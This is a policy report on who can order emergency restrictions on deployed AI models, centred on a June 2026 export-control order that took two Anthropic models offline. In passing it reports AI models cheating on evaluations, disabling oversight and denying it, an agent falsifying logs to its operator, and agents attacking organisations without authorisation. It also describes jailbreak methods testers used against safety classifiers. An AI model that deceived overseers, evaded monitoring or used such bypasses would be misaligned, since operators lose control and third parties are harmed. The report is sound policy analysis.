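# Emergency decisions about deployed AI models: who has the legal power to act and who has the technical knowledge

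## What an emergency decision about a deployed model involves

In an emergency decision about a deployed AI model, a public body decides within hours or days whether to restrict a model that people outside its developer can already use. A typical case might begin at noon, when a security researcher tells the government about a flaw in a chatbot that went on sale a week ago. A certain way of phrasing requests (a "jailbreak") gets past the chatbot's safeguards and produces working code for breaking into hospital networks, the researcher says. The developer replies that the code is crude and that rival products will write it too. An official has until evening to decide whether to leave the model alone, demand a repair or order it offline. If she orders it offline, businesses in dozens of countries will lose a tool they are using. She may have the legal power to give the order but no colleague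 who can tell whether the code works. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a similar case from 12 June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order led the company Anthropic to take two of its models offline worldwide.

### Two senses of competence

An AI emergency calls for competence in both the legal and the everyday sense. In law, a competent authority is the body that holds a given power, here the power to order someone to do or stop something. In everyday speech, competence is the ability to do the job, which here requires staff, testing tools and enough access to the model to judge how dangerous it is and what would fix it. A competence mismatch exists when a body has only the legal authority or only the technical expertise.

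Courts often have the legal power to act but not the technical knowledge. A judge can order a company to delete a model, but outsiders cannot easily confirm the deletion, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that a court issuing a single order may lack the access and skill to check. The British government has technical knowledge through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most advanced models and reported in July 2026 that every one it tested had tried to cheat on its evaluations. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

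Older industries have had the same problem. US safety law assigns the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to qualified operators, while the worker who first sees the danger may only refuse to keep working. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one.

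Perez also tried to measure what is missing when nobody stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models from rival developers classify 1,213 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Nothing halted the system in 972 of them. In 632 of those, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 of these cases and technology in the other 126. But technology was more often what was missing in the incidents that most resemble an emergency, including 51 of 64 cases of physical harm and 30 of 35 cases where the system acted on its own over several steps.

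These figures need some care because the two language models agreed only about 60% of the time on whether a stop was feasible. The coding rules also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps by convention, which raises the legal share. Perez recorded whether a means of stopping each system existed but not whether any official understood the system, so the study is better evidence of missing legal power than of missing expertise.

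### From the first report to the review

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on cybersecurity practice to set out a response process for AI developers: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. In that process, the same company judges the danger and acts on it. When a government steps in, one organisation usually judges the danger and another orders the response, and the process then has five steps: report, assessment, order, execution and review.

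The report may come from the developer's own monitoring staff, an outside researcher, a customer or a victim. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited checking by independent evaluators. If a developer overlooks a danger or keeps quiet about it, officials may not know there is a decision to make until the harm is obvious. Victims tend to see only the effects. In July 2026, for example, the AI company Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced it to its own AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

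Assessment means finding out whether the report is true and how much it matters. Testers at the developer, in a government unit or at an outside laboratory try to reproduce the behaviour and estimate how much it helps an attacker. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that a three-day review can be useful, even though developers test their own models for months, because an emergency review is triage, in which testers check one specific claim against measurements they already hold from before the model's release. This works only if somebody took those measurements, and it works better for a jailbreak, which a tester can try directly, than for a pattern of harm spread over thousands of conversations.

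Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, argues that before restricting an American model that its vendor controls, officials should show that people cannot already get the same capability from freely downloadable or foreign models, since otherwise the restriction does not improve security. That goes too far, because a restriction can still help where the alternative is harder to use or less reliable. But any assessment should include the comparison, which requires testers who know the other models on the market. A bad assessment leads the official either to leave a real danger in place or to cut off a useful service over a false alarm.

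An official with legal authority, or a judge whom the official asks, then issues the order. A government that lacks the authority can only ask the company to cooperate, or stretch a law written for something else. Rasser treats creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings as separate problems, and wants Congress to solve both. Officials with clear authority may still act too late if nobody has agreed when they should use it, and Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a system's escape from human control should set off an emergency response. Companies also act without any order. In Perez's data, something stopped the system in 241 incidents. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product, ended 76 of these, orders from an agency or the executive ended 58, and court orders ended 41. Infrastructure providers cut off the system in another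 34, and automatic technical stops ended the other 32.

Engineers at the developer, the cloud company or whoever else runs the model carry out the decision. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, lists shutdown protocols, circuit breakers and ways of deploying patches among the tools that a crisis response needs, and somebody has to build these beforehand. A company without the right control will restrict more than the order requires. In June 2026, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so an order about foreigners resulted in everyone losing access. Execution can also fail in the other direction, so that the model keeps running despite the order. Even after an agent is halted, tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent may still take effect.

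In the review, the body that gave the order, the testers and sometimes the courts share the job of confirming that the repair works, deciding whether to lift the restriction and finding out what went wrong. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a government agency would first coordinate emergency containment and then investigate the cause, using a power to gather information that includes extensive access to query the model. Without a review, a restriction can stay in place after the reason for it has gone, or be lifted because the company negotiated well.

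### Where the model runs

How much an order can achieve depends heavily on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy.

A hosted model runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. The weights never leave those servers. The developer can add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, and the change reaches every user at once. People who discuss "switching off" an AI model usually assume it is hosted this way.

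Licensing divides control of a model between its developer and the firm that runs it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes an invented but plausible case in which a developer licenses its weights to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented space in a shared data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the machines. An order addressed to the developer would leave the agent running, so officials would have to find the firm or the data centre's operator and issue a binding order to one of them. In the scenario, the agent also feeds the firm falsified logs, so the firm, which could stop the agent, sees nothing wrong.

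Open-weight models are files that anyone can download. Once a developer has released one, nobody can recall or contain it, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says its safeguards are relatively easy to remove. An order could still make a website take down its copy or a cloud company stop serving the model, but that would slow casual users more than determined ones. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them, and Maldonado concludes that it is most useful to intervene before publication.

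A model can move from one of these groups to another. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone leaks the weights of a company's best model, and strangers use the leaked copy to develop attacks on the filters of a second company's hosted model. The second company withdraws its product, even though that model's weights never left its control.

### The range of measures

Between doing nothing and a blackout lie several measures that an official can order or request.

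| Measure | What changes | Who carries it out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New safeguard | A filter or a safety classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) blocks the dangerous behaviour | Developer | Attackers may find another way round it |
| Limits on use | Some users lose access, or everyone gets fewer requests or fewer features | Developer, or the firm that deploys the model | Attackers may take over approved accounts |
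| Suspension | Nobody can use the model until the developer fixes it | Developer or cloud company | Products built on the model stop working |
| Shutdown of facilities | The machines stop | Data-centre operator or electricity utility | Other customers on the same site lose service too |

The middle rows cover the widest range of measures. Those listed by O'Brien and colleagues include caps on prompts per hour, bans on high-stakes uses, shorter memory within a conversation, and limits on a model's ability to browse the web or call other software. Developers can combine these. In one of the paper's scenarios, people use a model to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country. The company responds by restoring an old cap on prompts per hour for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services.

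Milder measures are not always enough. In the leaked-weights scenario, the company considers keeping its service open to approved customers, then decides that attackers could break into those accounts and withdraws the model entirely. Rasser proposes matching the measure to the finding: a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, temporary restrictions and controlled access for a high-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass, and an emergency order only for an acute threat to national security. The scheme is sensible, but it depends on the assessment step, because an official who cannot tell a narrow jailbreak from a broad one cannot choose the right measure.

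Delay makes suspending a model more disruptive. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither yet had customers whose own products depended on it. Suddenly withdrawing a widely used model can cause economic damage or, in some industries, even deaths. Shutting down facilities is a still cruder measure, and Colgan and colleagues place cutting the electricity last in their series of escalating responses.

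### Three kinds of danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates malicious use of AI from malfunctions, which include both reliability problems and loss of control. An official looking for the right experts needs a slightly different division, into misuse by people, harm to a model's own users, and a system acting outside its operator's control.

Misuse is the use of the model to hurt others, for example by writing an attack on a computer network or planning a biological weapon. Judging a report of misuse requires specialists in the relevant field, who can say whether the model's output would work and whether it saves the attacker effort. It may also require secret intelligence about who is likely to try. The developer knows the model better than these specialists do but may know less about the weapon.

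Harm to users is a different kind of emergency. Perez found 51 incidents of physical harm in which the stopping technology was missing. Of these, 18 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, and most of those concerned self-harm or bad medical advice. Vulnerability researchers can do little in such cases, which call for clinicians and product-safety investigators. These experts need records of conversations, which the developer holds and which raise privacy questions. The danger may also be visible only across many users, so no single report looks like an emergency.

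The third kind is loss of control, which Somani and colleagues define as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" and unintended, potentially catastrophic consequences follow. Colgan and colleagues adopt this definition and add that officials can order the owner to act in cases of misuse or ordinary failure, but after a loss of control the owner may be unable to obey. Responding requires people who can trace running copies of the model and stolen passwords across networks. They also have to distrust the evidence, because in laboratory tests that Perez surveys, models disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it.

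It is unclear how common this danger is. The laboratory tests used contrived situations, and Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop among his 1,213 incidents. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), however, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents in the weeks before 24 August 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test with reduced safeguards, so a legal power that covers only models in public use might not have applied to them.

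On the first evening, nobody may know which kind of danger it is. Hugging Face's staff could see an intruder but could not tell whether criminals or another company's agents were behind it. An official would not have known then which experts to call or whom to order to stop.

### Six questions about any power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers are asking for AI kill switches without settling who would use one, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Perez divides the problem into four questions: what anyone can technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. This report adds two more, how quickly the power can be used and how an order ends, and asks all six of each legal power.

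1. Who may act? Some officials can issue an order themselves and others must ask a court. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to petition a federal judge.
2. On what finding? A statute may demand proof of harm, a likely danger or only a minister's opinion about national security, and the lower the bar, the less the official needs to know about the model.
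3. How fast? An emergency order takes effect before the usual hearing, consultation or court review. The time that counts runs from the report to the change on the servers, including any days that go into finding an expert.
4. Against whom? A power over developers may miss the firm that runs a licensed copy, and a power over data centres may not allow anyone to demand a new filter.
5. On whose technical judgement? The law may require the official to consult a testing body, permit it or leave it out, in which case the official may end up relying on the developer or on whoever made the complaint.
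6. How does the order end? It can lapse on a date, as orders under the US Clean Air Act do after at most 60 days, or last until someone certifies a repair. Otherwise the parties have to negotiate, as they did in June 2026, when by Maldonado's account the settlement left no published standard for what had satisfied the government.

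## Which government bodies can assess an advanced model

American and British officials who need a technical judgement on a model can turn to four public bodies: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States, and AISI in Britain. None of these four bodies can order a developer to change or withdraw a model, and what they know about a model depends mostly on what its developer agrees to show them. The European Union has a scientific panel for similar work.

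### CAISI

CAISI is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. It has since changed its name again, but most documents still call it CAISI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

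The centre has no statute of its own. In June 2026, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, and the bill would authorise $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the work would cost. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire.

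Its leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns lost the director's job after four days in April 2026, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, though a department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the head of NIST was still running the centre as well as NIST.

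Formally, CAISI has wide access to developers' models. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements since 2024, which the government has renegotiated. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* explains that the new agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. In June 2026 CAISI tested Fable 5, one of the two Anthropic models that the Commerce Department restricted that month.

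### The NSA and CISA

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It does not publish its budget or staff numbers. Since June 2026, its director has been responsible, under an executive order rather than a statute, for deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities. That designation does not by itself restrict a model. The tests are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which models the agency has examined or how well.

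Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. Staff who use a model in real operations probably know its strengths better than most testers do. But the agency has a reason to want the model to stay available, at least for its own use.

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, has had a basis in statute since 2018. It defends civilian government networks and helps hospitals, utilities and other operators of critical infrastructure. It can issue binding directives to federal agencies but not to AI companies. In an emergency, CISA would be more useful for its knowledge of ongoing attacks than for testing a model. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that CISA contribute threat data while CAISI leads the evaluations.

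Both agencies received new AI work in June 2026 without dedicated money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order relies on existing appropriations and leaves the resources for benchmarking unclear. The order also expands hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force programme. The programme had brought in only ten employees by then, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*.

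### AISI

AISI is a unit of the British government's technology department. Its budget is about eight times CAISI's, or roughly $80 million a year, going by the comparison in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its technical team had more than 30 researchers in May 2024. It works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

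AISI publishes far more than the American bodies do. In 2026 it reported on the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That September it found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Its researchers also study persuasion and flattery by chatbots, which gives it some expertise in harm to a model's own users.

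Testing can itself be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack on a software supply chain, and tightened the security of its test systems. An agency that sets up a test in one evening has less time for such precautions.

### What depends on the company's consent

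A government can test open-weight models, unlike closed ones, without the developer's agreement, but nobody can recall them after release. CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, in July 2026, the month of its release. Khanna quotes their finding that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development".

A hosted model is easier to withdraw but harder to examine. An official can test a reported jailbreak from an ordinary account, which may be enough to show that it works. But only the developer can supply a version of the model without safeguards, or the records that show whether other people have used the jailbreak. CAISI cannot compel the developer to hand these over, so a developer that thinks the report is exaggerated can refuse. The official then has to decide on partial evidence or find another agency that can use a legal power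 to put pressure on the company.

The agreements may also work less well if a company's disclosures can lead to a restriction. According to the Atlantic Council article, companies may then stop sharing information with CAISI. The largest developers seem unlikely to refuse outright because they want good relations with the government, and OpenAI publicly called for a stronger CAISI in June 2026. A company could more easily share information late, or share less than the testers need. Smaller and newer developers may have no agreement, in which case they would spend the first hours of an emergency negotiating one.

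### How testers assess a model

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest public account of how CAISI and AISI work with a developer. Over about a year, both institutes tested the safety classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The testers first needed access, so Anthropic gave them several early versions of the classifiers and a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also supplied descriptions of how the safeguards worked, lists of known weaknesses and detailed rules on what the classifiers should block. Unlike ordinary users, who learn only that a request failed, the testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked and tell whether a new wording came closer to getting through.

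The testers then developed attacks on the unprotected model and refined them against increasingly strong defences. They found they could get past an early classifier by falsely stating in the prompt that a human had already reviewed the content. They hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into pieces that each looked harmless. They also built software that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which works for many different harmful requests.

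In an emergency, testers would try to reproduce an attack that someone else had reported. If they couldn't reproduce it quickly, that would not prove the report wrong. In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites for its user, and found two flaws that could let an attacker take over the session. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws "useless" because of other protections. CAISI then combined the flaws with a known way of hijacking agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

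Testers also have to compare the model with others. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It also found that AI agents do better when testers allow them more computing power. A quick test that uses little computing power may therefore understate a danger, and a comparison between models is fair only if each gets the same amount.

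Finally, testers attack the repaired safeguards. How long the repair takes depends on the flaw. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed the problems in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. One of the universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers led the company to restructure its safeguards rather than patch them, a much larger job. The Anthropic work also benefited from daily contact at critical stages between people who already knew the system. Outside evaluators with less time have struggled to reach firm conclusions, according to the researcher Theo Bearman in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*.

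### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Section 3 of the order, on advanced models, divides the work among several agencies. The table follows the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

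| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | White House officials, and Commerce through NIST |
| Decide whether a model meets the threshold | The NSA director | White House officials, CISA and, as appropriate, others in the Defense Department |
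| Design a voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | White House officials, and Commerce through NIST |

The order does not mention CAISI. It gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, a right to be consulted on the process and the framework, but not on whether a particular model meets the threshold. The reference to NIST was a late addition and did not appear in a draft that *Politico* had seen.

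Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft set the limit at 90 days, and the White House postponed the signing after companies objected to overregulation. These steps all apply before a model's release, and Section 3 contains no procedure for a model already on sale.

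Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies can still restrict new models under their existing legal powers, which section 5 preserves. Section 5 also prevents companies from using the order as a basis for suing the government. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, noted that 3(c) does not cover export controls and that a designated model would be a strong candidate for them. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic on 12 June, ten days after the signing.

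Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this on 9 June from unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

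NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released between June and August 2026, as well as draft guidance on testing, so later reports that the centre "stopped publishing" are slightly overstated. But Khanna cites reports that the latest assessments of Chinese models left out findings on propaganda and censorship, and that CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

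### The unpublished framework

The White House announced in early August that it had finished its AI model evaluation framework on time. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The framework itself is not, but an official told reporters that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", The Next Web reported. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed the framework in Washington on 4 August (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

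The government had still not published it by mid-October. The public does not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to the American models that much of its work focuses on.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that companies now need the government's permission to release models in practice, even though no law requires it. In his account, the order against Anthropic showed every developer what the government could do to a company that displeased it. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The wider release followed in July, after the administration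 had given what *Axios* called "the green light".

*#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that when the benchmark is classified, a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. This secrecy adds to the pressure to take part, and the choice of trusted partners also makes taking part commercially valuable.

The GPT-5.6 release is good evidence that companies feel they must comply. It is less clear what would happen to a company that skipped the review. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic over a reported jailbreak in a model already on sale, not over a failure to submit it for testing. In July, the Congressional Research Service warned of the opposite risk, that major developers might decline to take part and leave gaps in what the government knows. Both problems come from the lack of a binding rule, since the government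 cannot count on access or show companies the limits of what it may ask for.

### Security agencies or a standards body

Supporters of giving this work to security agencies point to the agencies' skills. The NSA knows which foreign groups are attacking American networks and how, and its staff can tell working attack code from code that only looks dangerous. Republican senator Budd (2026) called the NSA's cybersecurity expertise "world-class" in a letter to the White House. Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, described the classified benchmarks as an important step towards managing the risks systematically. Developers also find it harder to train their models to pass secret tests.

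One argument against classified testing is that it is less transparent. The Atlantic Council article would make CAISI the lead evaluator because it is a standards body working under public agreements, and because companies cannot plan for a standard they cannot see. In an emergency, a company that receives an order based on a classified finding may also be unable to show that the testers made a mistake. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible.

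Moving the work to another body would not easily make it independent. The NSA is a customer for the models it judges, and CAISI is not well protected from political pressure. In the ABC News story, two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings to suit the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

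The order's benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities. Bearman wants the threshold to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and models that can speed up AI research on their own. Bearman also notes that independent evaluators appear to have no role, even though government testers may not keep up with the number of new models. In the same collection, Joe O'Brien warns that hiring and security clearances move too slowly for a crisis and proposes a reserve of experts who already hold clearances.

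The NSA is probably the best agency to consult about a report of hacking tools. CAISI's remit is wider and includes biological and chemical weapons, but it also concerns national security, so an American official dealing with a chatbot that encourages self-harm would need to consult another body.

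## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls for the first time to cut off an AI model already in wide public use, as Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Officials issued the binding order about a day after the first warning and lifted it 18 days later.

### The release and the report

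Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the company's most capable models to find and repair software weaknesses.

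Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company said it had received explicit approval. No law made any agency responsible for approving the release. Officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, but agencies had not yet finished the voluntary framework that the order called for.

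Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm quickly when the government asked. According to the *Post*, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and so before anyone had reported a jailbreak.

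The report came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. While testing Fable 5, Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt it into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Amazon told Anthropic about the finding first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. Cai and Haslett (2026) add in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, published in *Politico*, that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. At least five other companies, which Axios did not name, also called officials that evening or the next morning.

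### Friday 12 June

Senior officials including Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles met on Friday morning. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Time | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About noon | Officials ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A person close to Anthropic, to Cai and Haslett |
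| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic, to Axios |
| Afternoon | Amodei argues his case in three calls with about six senior officials | Officials, to Cai and Haslett |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| By 10 p.m. | Both models are offline | Herrera and Nolan |

An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, whereas people on Anthropic's side put the first contact around midday. In either case, Anthropic did not have time to fix the model, so the demand to fix or withdraw it within 90 minutes was in practice a demand to withdraw it. OpenAI had needed a business day to fix the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and that was quick.

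The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a private letter that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company. Anthropic needed a licence to give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. That included foreigners inside the United States, because the law treats releasing controlled technology to them as a "deemed export". The requirement would last "until further notice", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaking it.

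Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg also saw a copy and reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, in a story carried by News Times (2026). The two reports are compatible, since a letter can name a type of risk without giving evidence for it. Lawyers dispute whether export law extends this far, and an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada has sued to overturn the order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

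Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, in less than five hours. Its other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix this or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as writing that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first said the issue was not real and that it would do nothing.

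Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the issue. In its 12 June statement, the company called the bypass narrow and said it had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic also complained that the government had offered only verbal evidence, though by then the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It later shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Moussouris told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions that defenders normally ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

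By 30 June Anthropic had tested the comparison more carefully. It found that many less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The company was judging its own product while that product was off the market, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

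The demonstration weakens one part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic mentioned only finding vulnerabilities in its first statement, and in its second it called the bypass "routine defensive cybersecurity work". But in a later post on its safeguards, it lists exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. By that standard the safeguards failed, although they let through something an attacker could get elsewhere.

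The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. If people can easily get round the safeguards, it argues, the public version carries much the same danger, and governments intervene over comparable risks in other technologies. This reasoning holds for a universal jailbreak, but according to Anthropic, nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June. A narrow bypass unlocks only one behaviour, so officials needed to know which kind Amazon had found.

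Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross on Sunday 14 June. It had more than 40 signatories that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. The letter noted that Fable's protections had been so strict at launch that people in the field joked about them. It asked for rules made through a democratic process and for enforcement that gives companies time to fix a flaw (Defense One, 2026). Several signatories run security companies that might want to use Fable, but they also know defenders' work well.

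The public evidence suggests the bypass was minor, but the government may have had more evidence than it released. Nolan cites a *Semafor* report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a good reason to hurry, but *Semafor* could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

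Officials also gave a reason that had little to do with the bypass. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Repairing the bypass should have been enough to end the order if the bypass was the danger, as Sacks wrote, but would have changed little if the danger was that government networks could not withstand a model this capable.

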